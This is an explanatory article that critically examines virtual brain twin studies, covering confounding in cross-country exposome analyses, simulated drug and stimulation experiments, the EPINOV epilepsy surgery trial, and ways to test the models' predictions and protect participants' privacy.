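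### What "adjusting for country" can mean

It is puzzling that the twin study's results held after an adjustment for country. The usual adjustment gives each country its own baseline:

y = α_c + βX_c + error,

where y is a person's brain feature, α_c is the baseline of country c, and X_c is the national indicator. Suppose that two countries have pollution levels of 10 and 30, and average brain scores of 50 and 54. If β is 0.2, both baselines are 48. If β is 0, the baselines are 50 and 54, and if β is 1, they are 40 and 24. All three versions fit the data perfectly. Once every country has its own baseline, a national indicator has nothing left to explain, and the data can't determine its effect.

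One solution is to treat the baselines as random draws from a bell curve. This favours values of β that require only small differences between baselines, such as 0.2 in the example. The method accounts for similarities between people from the same country, but the estimate is still based on 16 values. It also assumes that the baselines are unrelated to the indicator. If cleaner countries have better hospitals, that assumption is false, and the estimated effect of clean air includes the effect of the hospitals.

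The adjustment makes more sense if the indicator varies within countries. Researchers can then give each country its own baseline and compare residents of dirtier and cleaner cities in the same country. If participants in one country were scanned in different years, researchers could also use changes in the indicator over time. An association that held up in either comparison would be much stronger evidence, because nothing constant within a country could have produced it.

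The team might instead have adjusted for broad regions, such as Latin America and Europe, or repeated the analysis with each country left out. Some machine-learning methods can include both national indicators and a separate baseline for each country, but they divide the effect between the two using built-in penalties that have nothing to do with the brain. Any of these approaches could reasonably be described as taking account of country, but they support very different conclusions.

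### Wealth, scanners and recruitment

Rich countries tend to have cleaner air and water, longer schooling, better healthcare and more secure democracies. If national wealth correlates at −0.8 with pollution and at 0.7 with some brain feature, pollution and that feature will correlate at −0.56 (−0.8 × 0.7) even if pollution has no effect on the brain. A correlation of that size is enough to pass the threshold for 16 countries.

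Adjusting for wealth helps, but it also makes the estimated effect of pollution about 1.7 times as uncertain, in a sample that was already small. Wealth and pollution have a correlation of −0.8, so wealth accounts for 64% of the variation in pollution, leaving only 36% for estimating a separate effect.

If all seven domains vary with national wealth, the seven associations could be one association that the team measured seven times. It would then be premature to single out soil quality or elections as the condition that matters, even if living conditions as a whole do affect the brain.

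Comparisons between neighbourhoods have the same difficulty. *Multi‐Omic Associations of Epigenetic Age Acceleration*, which examines ageing through chemical marks on DNA, reports faster ageing in areas where more residents had little education. It also links the pace of ageing to crime and green space. But it notes that a person's socioeconomic status may determine both where they live and what they eat, and that diet is the more likely influence on ageing.

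Differences between scanners are harder to adjust for, because scanner noise may appear as weaker coupling in the fitted model. If each scanner is used in only one country, giving each its own baseline removes all differences between countries, just as separate national baselines do. The 34-country study adjusted for scanner type, which can preserve an association with living conditions but does not remove differences between machines of the same type.

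Researchers could solve this problem by scanning the same few volunteers, perhaps ten, in all 16 countries. Any consistent difference between countries in the volunteers' results would come from the equipment, and researchers could subtract it.

The participants may also be unrepresentative of their countries. Part of the Spanish data in the 34-country study came from ALFA+, which the BarcelonaBeta Brain Research Centre describes as a group of healthy adults with a raised genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease. Another country's volunteers might be university staff or patients at a single memory clinic. When samples differ this much, a difference between two national averages may come from who took part.

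### From countries to people

Even a real pattern across countries may not hold for the people in them. In the invented example below, a higher brain score is better.

| | Pollution | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, countryside | 5 | 50 |
| Country A, city | 15 | 54 |
| Country B, countryside | 25 | 40 |
| Country B, city | 35 | 44 |

If half the people in each country live in the city, the national averages are a score of 52 at a pollution level of 10 and a score of 42 at a level of 30. For each extra unit of pollution, the score is 0.5 points lower across countries but 0.4 points higher within each country. Neither figure measures the effect of breathing the air, and the higher scores within countries may reflect better schools and hospitals in cities.

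A national indicator can't show whether a participant has precarious work. The Springer Nature Communities post on dementia prevention, by members of the 34-country team, nevertheless moves from national conditions to personal ones in its opening. It asks readers to imagine two people of the same age, one in a clean and democratic country, the other with precarious work and long commutes in a polluted and unequal one, and says nobody would expect their brains to age in the same way. That may be true, but many people in unequal countries live comfortably, and volunteers for brain research are perhaps more likely than others to be among them.

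According to the post, harmful combinations of exposures probably differ between countries, cities and neighbourhoods, and researchers need to identify them locally before recommending policies. This is a sensible limit on what the international comparisons can support.

The second analysis of the twins uses data about the participants themselves, so it doesn't have to infer individual circumstances from national figures. Personal finances vary within every country, so the team can compare richer and poorer people who share a government, a healthcare system and even a scanner. For a measure like this, each of the thousands of participants counts as a separate data point, and separate national baselines aren't a problem.

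### When illness comes first

In individual data, poor finances may be linked to unusual brain activity because dementia caused both. For example, frontotemporal degeneration can make people impulsive, and they may lose a job or spend the family's savings before anyone suspects a disease. National data largely avoid this problem because one person's dementia does not affect measures such as the quality of a country's elections.

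Adjusting for diagnosis removes only part of this problem. Two people with the same diagnosis can be at different stages, and the more severely ill person will probably have both more unusual brain activity and greater financial losses. The adjustment also misses undiagnosed disease.

The Harvard screen contains a hint of such reverse causation. Li and colleagues found that mood and sleep problems were most strongly associated with dementia early in the follow-up and less strongly later, as one would expect if some participants were already becoming ill and their low mood or poor sleep was an early symptom. The researchers recorded exposures only once, at the start. Since Alzheimer's disease may begin 20 years before its symptoms, even 15 years of follow-up can't rule out that early disease led people to use computers less, for example.

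Childhood experiences can't result from dementia decades later, which makes them the most promising of the three individual links. However, researchers usually learn about childhood by asking people to recall it, and dementia or depression can change what they remember. Parents also pass on genes and circumstances, so a difficult childhood may be associated with brain differences it did not cause.

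In *Linking the exposome to the brain-behaviour phenotype*, Genon, Ibáñez and colleagues (2026) emphasise how hard it is to infer causes from population data, particularly because the exposome and the brain influence each other. They see generative models, the broad class that includes the digital twins, as one promising approach.

A simple check is to look at healthy people separately. *Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* relates people's social conditions to their speech age gap, which is the age a model predicts from a person's speech minus their actual age. Its individual measure of social conditions resembles the one in the twins' second analysis and combines education, food insecurity, finances, healthcare access and early life. Better conditions correlated with smaller gaps, at −0.28 in healthy people and −0.13 in people with Alzheimer's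 disease.

The link was stronger in healthy people, but it should have been weak or absent in them if it arose mainly because dementia makes people poorer. Education could still explain much of the link, since people with more schooling may speak differently at any age. The twin team could run the same check on its own data, using only healthy participants and testing finances, healthcare and childhood separately from education.

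The environment probably affects how people age. Argentieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating the environmental and genetic architectures of aging and mortality* that human lifespan has nearly doubled in 200 years, far too short a time for genes to account for the change. But this doesn't show which conditions affect brain activity, or by how much.

Studies of actual changes in people's surroundings could help answer that. The sources that Genon, Ibáñez and colleagues cite include a trial that measured residents' mental health after randomly chosen areas of vacant land were turned green, and a countrywide natural experiment on the built environment and physical activity. Researchers could also scan people before and after their city closes a coal-fired power station, and compare them with people in a city that keeps one. Each person would serve as their own baseline, and both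 groups could be scanned on the same model of scanner.

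## Experiments on a simulated brain

Researchers could take a twin fitted to a patient's scan, change one parameter while keeping the others fixed, and run the simulation again to see whether the activity moves towards the pattern of healthy people of similar age. Trinity College Dublin's release gives the example of changing glutamate and GABA signalling, guided by maps of receptor density. This is a proposed use of the twins, not a result of the twin study.

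*Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* argues that trials on whole populations overlook differences between individuals. A doctor who gives a patient a drug also can't know how the same patient would have done without it. Researchers can run a twin with and without a simulated treatment, and can even use the same random noise in both runs, so that any difference must come from the treatment. But this establishes cause and effect only within the model's equations.

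A simple measure of success is

improvement = D_before − D_after,

where D is the distance between the simulated table of correlations and the average table of healthy people. An improvement in this score doesn't always mean a repair. In the two-region model from the discussion of fitting, the correlation is c/a, where c is the coupling and a is how quickly each region returns to rest. Healthy people have c = 0.4 and a = 1. Suppose a patient's coupling has risen to 0.5, and a simulated drug strengthens inhibition until a is 1.25. The correlation falls from 0.5 back to the healthy 0.4, so the treatment looks like a complete success. The coupling is still too strong, though, and shared fluctuations now last 20% less time than in healthy people. The drug has added a second abnormality that hides the first.

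### Which terms a drug would change

In the DMF, the effect of glutamate depends on J_NMDA, which appears in three places: the excitatory population's input to itself, its input from other regions, and the input to the inhibitory population. The effect of GABA on excitatory neurons is J_i S_I. Researchers could combine these terms with receptor maps by replacing

J_NMDA with J_NMDA (1 + s_N N_i), and J_i with J_i (1 + s_G R_i).

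N_i and R_i are the densities of NMDA and GABA receptors in region i, scaled from 0 to 1, and s_N and s_G are the strengths of the drug's effects. If s_G is 0.2, inhibition becomes 20% stronger in the region with the highest density of GABA receptors and 10% stronger in a region where R_i is 0.5. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors would have a negative s_N.

The effects are hard to predict without running the equations. If a drug lowers J_NMDA by 10% in the isolated region from the worked example, excitatory firing falls from about 3.1 to 2.8 Hz. It would fall to 2.1 Hz if inhibition stayed constant, but the inhibitory neurons also lose some of their input and so inhibit the excitatory neurons less.

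The twins' self-regulation rule would cancel the drug's effect in the GABA experiment. If the drug multiplies inhibition by 1.2, the rule lowers J_i from 1 to 0.83, which brings the product of the two factors back to 1. Every other term is unchanged, so the simulated activity returns to exactly what it was before the drug. To see the drug's effect, researchers would have to switch off the rule or examine the activity before the region adapts. A change in J_NMDA would have a lasting effect because it also weakens the links between regions, which the rule does not restore.

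### Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness*, used a receptor map to simulate propofol, an anaesthetic that strengthens the effect of GABA. They had functional MRI scans of 16 volunteers, both awake and under sedation so deep that only physical stimulation could rouse them. The receptor map came from PET scans of 16 other healthy people.

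Their DMF covered 68 cortical regions. They chose G to match the awake group's functional connectivity dynamics, then kept it fixed. To add the receptor map, they changed the gain in the inhibitory neurons' response to current from g_I to g_I (1 + s R_i), and tried values of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02.

The researchers also compared 21 patients who had long-lasting disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury with 20 healthy people. Ten of the patients showed no behavioural signs of awareness, and 11 were minimally conscious.

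| | Best s when conscious | Best s when unconscious or impaired | Did the real map fit better than a shuffled one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.02 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Brain injury | 0.02 | 0.40 | No |

The researchers tuned s to the anaesthetised scans, so the model's better match to them afterwards is unsurprising. The tests with altered receptor maps are more informative. For propofol, the fit became significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the receptor densities among regions or gave every region the average density. The locations of the receptors therefore mattered, as expected for a drug that acts on them. However, as in the 2022 ageing study, the significance tests compared simulation runs, not people.

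Luppi and colleagues interpret the higher s as more inhibition, but in their formula a higher gain only makes the response steeper. Inhibitory neurons fire faster with a higher gain if their input is above the threshold current, and more slowly if it is below. At the threshold, they fire at 11.5 Hz whatever the gain. In the isolated region, their input is below the threshold, so raising the gain by 52% at first cuts their firing from 3.9 to 2.0 Hz, and the excitatory neurons eventually settle at about 4.8 Hz instead of 3.1. The full model may behave differently because it has noise and links that push some regions above the threshold, but it would be worth checking the simulated firing rates before describing the change as stronger inhibition.

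In their other virtual experiment, the researchers replaced the healthy fibre table with the patients' average table. The model, which had matched healthy people better than patients, then matched patients better. Randomly rewiring the healthy table had a similar effect, but rewiring it into a regular lattice did not.

The patients' table also made the model match the propofol scans better than the awake ones, although propofol had not damaged the volunteers' fibres. Luppi and colleagues conclude that stronger inhibition and disordered fibres have equivalent effects on brain activity. A drug caused the change in these volunteers, yet a simulated injury also moved the model towards the propofol scans. When the cause of a patient's illness is unknown, a virtual experiment that reproduces the patient's scans could therefore easily suggest the wrong cause.

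Averages can also mislead about treatment. Some patients with disorders of consciousness wake up after taking zolpidem, which strengthens the effect of GABA. A model of the average patient, with its apparent excess of inhibition, would suggest avoiding such a drug. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may differ in these patients and plan to model individuals.

### Simulated treatment of dementia

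Herzog and Ibáñez also took part in a study by Sanz Perl, Fittipaldi and colleagues (2023), *Model-based whole-brain perturbational landscape of neurodegenerative diseases*, which simulated electrical stimulation in models of Alzheimer's disease and the behavioural form of frontotemporal degeneration. The researchers fitted one model to each group's average connectivity, splitting the Alzheimer's patients into two groups by the amount of damage to small blood vessels. Each of the 90 regions was a single oscillator, like those in the competition study, and its parameter *a* determined whether its activity faded or kept oscillating.

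The researchers then stimulated each of the 45 pairs of matching left and right regions in three ways: adding a regular wave, raising the parameter *a*, or lowering it. A neural network compressed each simulated table of correlations into two numbers, which were plotted as a point on a flat map. As the stimulation grew stronger, the point traced a path, and the researchers classified the paths by how close they came to the healthy group. They report different key regions for the two diseases.

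Trying 45 pairs in three ways gives 135 options, so some are likely to look good by chance. If none had a real effect, and random noise gave the improvement scores a standard deviation of 0.03, the best option would still appear to improve the fit by about 0.08. Rerunning that option with new random noise would show whether its improvement was due to chance.

The choice of targets also depends on which regions' parameters are assumed to vary together. Sanz Perl and colleagues grouped the regions first by functional network and then, separately, by tissue loss. The two sets of fitted parameters had a correlation of only about 0.5. They used the network grouping for all the participant groups so that they could compare them, although it fitted frontotemporal degeneration less well.

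The wave also only roughly approximates real treatment. It has the frequency of the local BOLD signal, with cycles lasting tens of seconds, while alternating-current stimulation through the scalp usually completes several to dozens of cycles per second. Trials of such stimulation in patients have had mixed results, and the researchers hope models will help choose better targets.

*Whole-Brain Network Models* describes how Stefanovski and colleagues simulated the effect of a drug. They used PET measurements of amyloid to set the balance of excitation and inhibition in each brain region, which reproduced EEG changes seen in Alzheimer's disease. Simulating memantine, which blocks NMDA receptors, reversed those changes. Doctors already prescribe memantine for Alzheimer's, but its benefits are modest, so restoring a healthy pattern in a simulation doesn't mean a drug will restore a patient's memory.

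### The March 2026 preprint on mental illness

*Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network*, a March 2026 preprint, comes closer to testing a virtual experiment on real people. Its models combine each person's anatomy with activity recorded during a task, and simulate neurons instead of average activity in whole regions. They reproduce a small network of cortical and deeper brain structures that is associated with symptoms across several psychiatric diagnoses.

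The researchers strengthened or weakened excitatory and inhibitory synapses in each model. The same change raised the network's activity in some people and lowered it in others. The researchers used these responses to group people and to predict how symptoms would develop. They also report that functional MRI data from a separate drug study confirmed the prediction that a person's network response depends on the network's state before the drug.

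This is the right kind of evidence, but a response can also depend on the starting point by chance. If repeated measurements of the network have a correlation of 0.6, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first scan will average only 0.6 standard deviations above it on the second, even without a drug. Those who start low will tend to rise. The prediction is convincing only if this dependence is stronger after the drug than after a placebo.

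The preprint may use a platform that is also called Digital Twin Brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), Lu and colleagues used this platform to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, with separate AMPA, NMDA, GABA-A and GABA-B receptors. A drug that acts on one receptor type therefore corresponds to a specific term in the equations. To make the fitting manageable, they first tuned a network of 0.2 billion neurons and used the result as a starting point for the full model. However, a functional MRI scan contains far too little information to determine the properties of billions of neurons, so most of the detail has to come from general assumptions.

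### Epilepsy surgery

Virtual brain twins are closest to clinical use in epilepsy. When drugs don't stop a patient's seizures, surgeons may remove or destroy the tissue where they start. This often fails, in many cases because doctors have not found all of that tissue. They can place electrodes in only a limited number of places inside the brain.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) combines a patient's MRI scans with recordings from these electrodes. It uses the Epileptor equations to simulate how seizures start and spread, according to EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twins*. Viktor Jirsa, who leads the project, told MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Neuroscience* that building a twin takes about 48 hours and the team can then operate on it a thousand times. Researchers simulate an operation simply by removing a region's links and checking whether the seizure still spreads.

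Earlier results came from patients who had already had surgery. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, in patients who still had seizures, an average of about 41% of the regions that the model identified as sources were false positives (a false discovery rate of 0.407), a larger share than in the other patients. Some of these regions may have been real sources that surgeons left in place, which would explain the continuing seizures. But difficult cases may also lead to both failed operations and poor model estimates.

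A randomised trial called EPINOV avoids this problem. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* describes 356 patients aged 12 to 65, split into two groups. Doctors plan treatment with the VEP's analysis for one group and without it for the other, and everyone knows which group a patient is in.

If each group has 178 patients and surgery succeeds in half of them, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/178), or about 5 percentage points. The observed difference would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant. Suppose the VEP changes the surgical plan for one patient in five and raises that patient's chance of success from 50% to 80%. The overall success rate would rise by only 6 points, so the trial could easily miss a benefit that matters a great deal to some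 patients.

The registry copy still lists the trial as enrolling, but Jirsa said in the undated MedicalExpo interview that recruitment and treatment had finished and the team was waiting for a year of follow-up on seizures. EBRAINS reports that he presented first insights on 9 December 2025. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, the evaluation was expected to end by late 2026, followed by data analysis in Marseille. The commercial version of the software will need further clinical testing before hospitals can use it.

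In one of the session's two patient cases, the model suggested that removing less tissue could also have stopped the seizures. Nobody can check this for that patient, because the surgeons have already operated. The comparison between randomised groups is much stronger evidence than cases like these.

Epilepsy is unusually well suited to virtual experiments. Seizures are large events that electrodes record directly, surgeons know which tissue they removed, and patients can tell within a year whether the surgery worked. A dementia drug would be harder to test this way, because it would act on many regions at once and the disease develops over decades. Researchers would also have to judge the twin against the BOLD signal, which is slow and indirect.

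### Simulating better air or healthcare

The idea of simulating a better environment is much harder to justify than simulating a drug. The HDMF has terms for receptors, but none for air pollution or access to a doctor. Researchers would first have to decide how such a change alters a parameter, perhaps with a rule like

G_after = G_before + k × (reduction in pollution).

The twin can calculate the activity that follows from the new G, but not the value of k. Suppose that global coupling is 0.1 lower on average in participants from places with ten more units of pollution, and researchers therefore set k to 0.01. When they simulate removing ten units, G rises by 0.1 and the activity comes to resemble that of people in cleaner places. This apparent benefit of clean air follows from their choice of k. As noted in the discussion of living conditions, richer places may have both cleaner air and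 healthier brains for other reasons. If so, the simulation will still show the whole difference as an effect of the air.

Real interventions could provide a better k. Researchers could give air purifiers to randomly chosen households, scan the residents before and after, and fit a twin to each scan. For healthcare, they could use an oversubscribed programme that allocates places by lottery. If one parameter consistently changed more in the group that received the intervention, they would have evidence about what to alter in other twins.

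Even then, the parameter might only be a stand-in for differences in people's hearts and blood vessels, which the model does not include. Pollution and poor healthcare can affect the brain through both. *From fragmented neurotechnologies to closed-loop brain health systems* argues that clinically useful brain twins should include conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and kidney problems, as well as the medicines a person takes.

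Once researchers have measured the effects of interventions separately, the twins could help predict their combined effect. For example, if cleaner air raises coupling and treating blood pressure reduces noise, the model can calculate what happens when both change. Because the model's equations aren't linear, the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A trial of both interventions together could test the prediction.

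### Tests that would count

*The coming decade of digital brain research* describes a cycle in which researchers use a digital twin to choose an intervention, then test the outcome and revise the model. The order matters because if researchers adjust a model after seeing how patients respond, a good match shows only that the model is flexible enough to fit the response.

To test the twins' predictions about a drug, the team could scan volunteers, fit their twins and publish a predicted change for each person before anyone takes the drug. Half the volunteers would then get the drug and half a placebo, and all would have a second scan. If the twins predict the drug's effects well, the predictions should match the changes in the drug group better than those in the placebo group.

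The team should also test whether one person's twin predicts a stranger's response as well as it predicts that person's own. It might, because Stuff, a technology site, reports that most brain twins perform barely better with a person's own wiring than with a random stranger's. Even then, the twins might still predict the average response, which would be useful for developing drugs.

A simple statistical model should get the same data. For a drug that acts on GABA receptors, it could be as basic as

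change in region i = b_0 + b_1 R_i,

with the two coefficients estimated from other volunteers. The twin's advantage is then

skill = 1 − (twin's mean squared error / simple model's mean squared error).

A skill of 0.2 means the twin's squared errors are 20% smaller than those from the receptor map alone, while zero or below means the simulation does not improve on the map.

Brain stimulation offers an even clearer outcome. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny*, analysed scans of two macaques that received deep brain stimulation while anaesthetised with propofol. Stimulating the centromedian thalamus woke the animals while they were still receiving the drug, but stimulating the ventral-lateral thalamus did not. A model could be tested on whether it predicts which target wakes the animals. With only two targets, it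 would be right half the time by guessing, so a convincing test would need more targets.

Predicting a second scan several years later would test whether the twins can follow ageing or disease, but noise makes this difficult. If a correlation measured in one scan has a standard error of 0.09, as in the discussion of fitting, the change between two scans has a standard error of about 0.13. A real decline of 0.05 would be too small to detect in a single pair of regions, so it would be better to predict summaries of many regions. The twins would need to outperform a simple model that assumes everyone changes by the average amount for their age and diagnosis.

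### What shared parameters could reveal

The team has shared the twins' parameters so that others can try such experiments, but this could put privacy at risk. Stuff describes each person's neural wiring as a kind of "brain fingerprint". If a shared twin includes the person's own fibre table, someone with another scan of that person might be able to match it to the twin and learn their diagnosis.

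Two or three fitted numbers are much less revealing. If each of three parameters can distinguish ten levels, they form at most 1,000 combinations, too few to single out everyone among 6,986 people. The accompanying details may be a greater risk. Exact age, sex, country and diagnosis (healthy or one of three conditions) form 83 × 2 × 16 × 4 = 10,624 combinations, more than the number of participants. Someone who knew that a 97-year-old neighbour had taken part might find that person's record without using the brain model. Publishing ages in ten-year bands would reduce this risk but make the data less useful for studying ageing.
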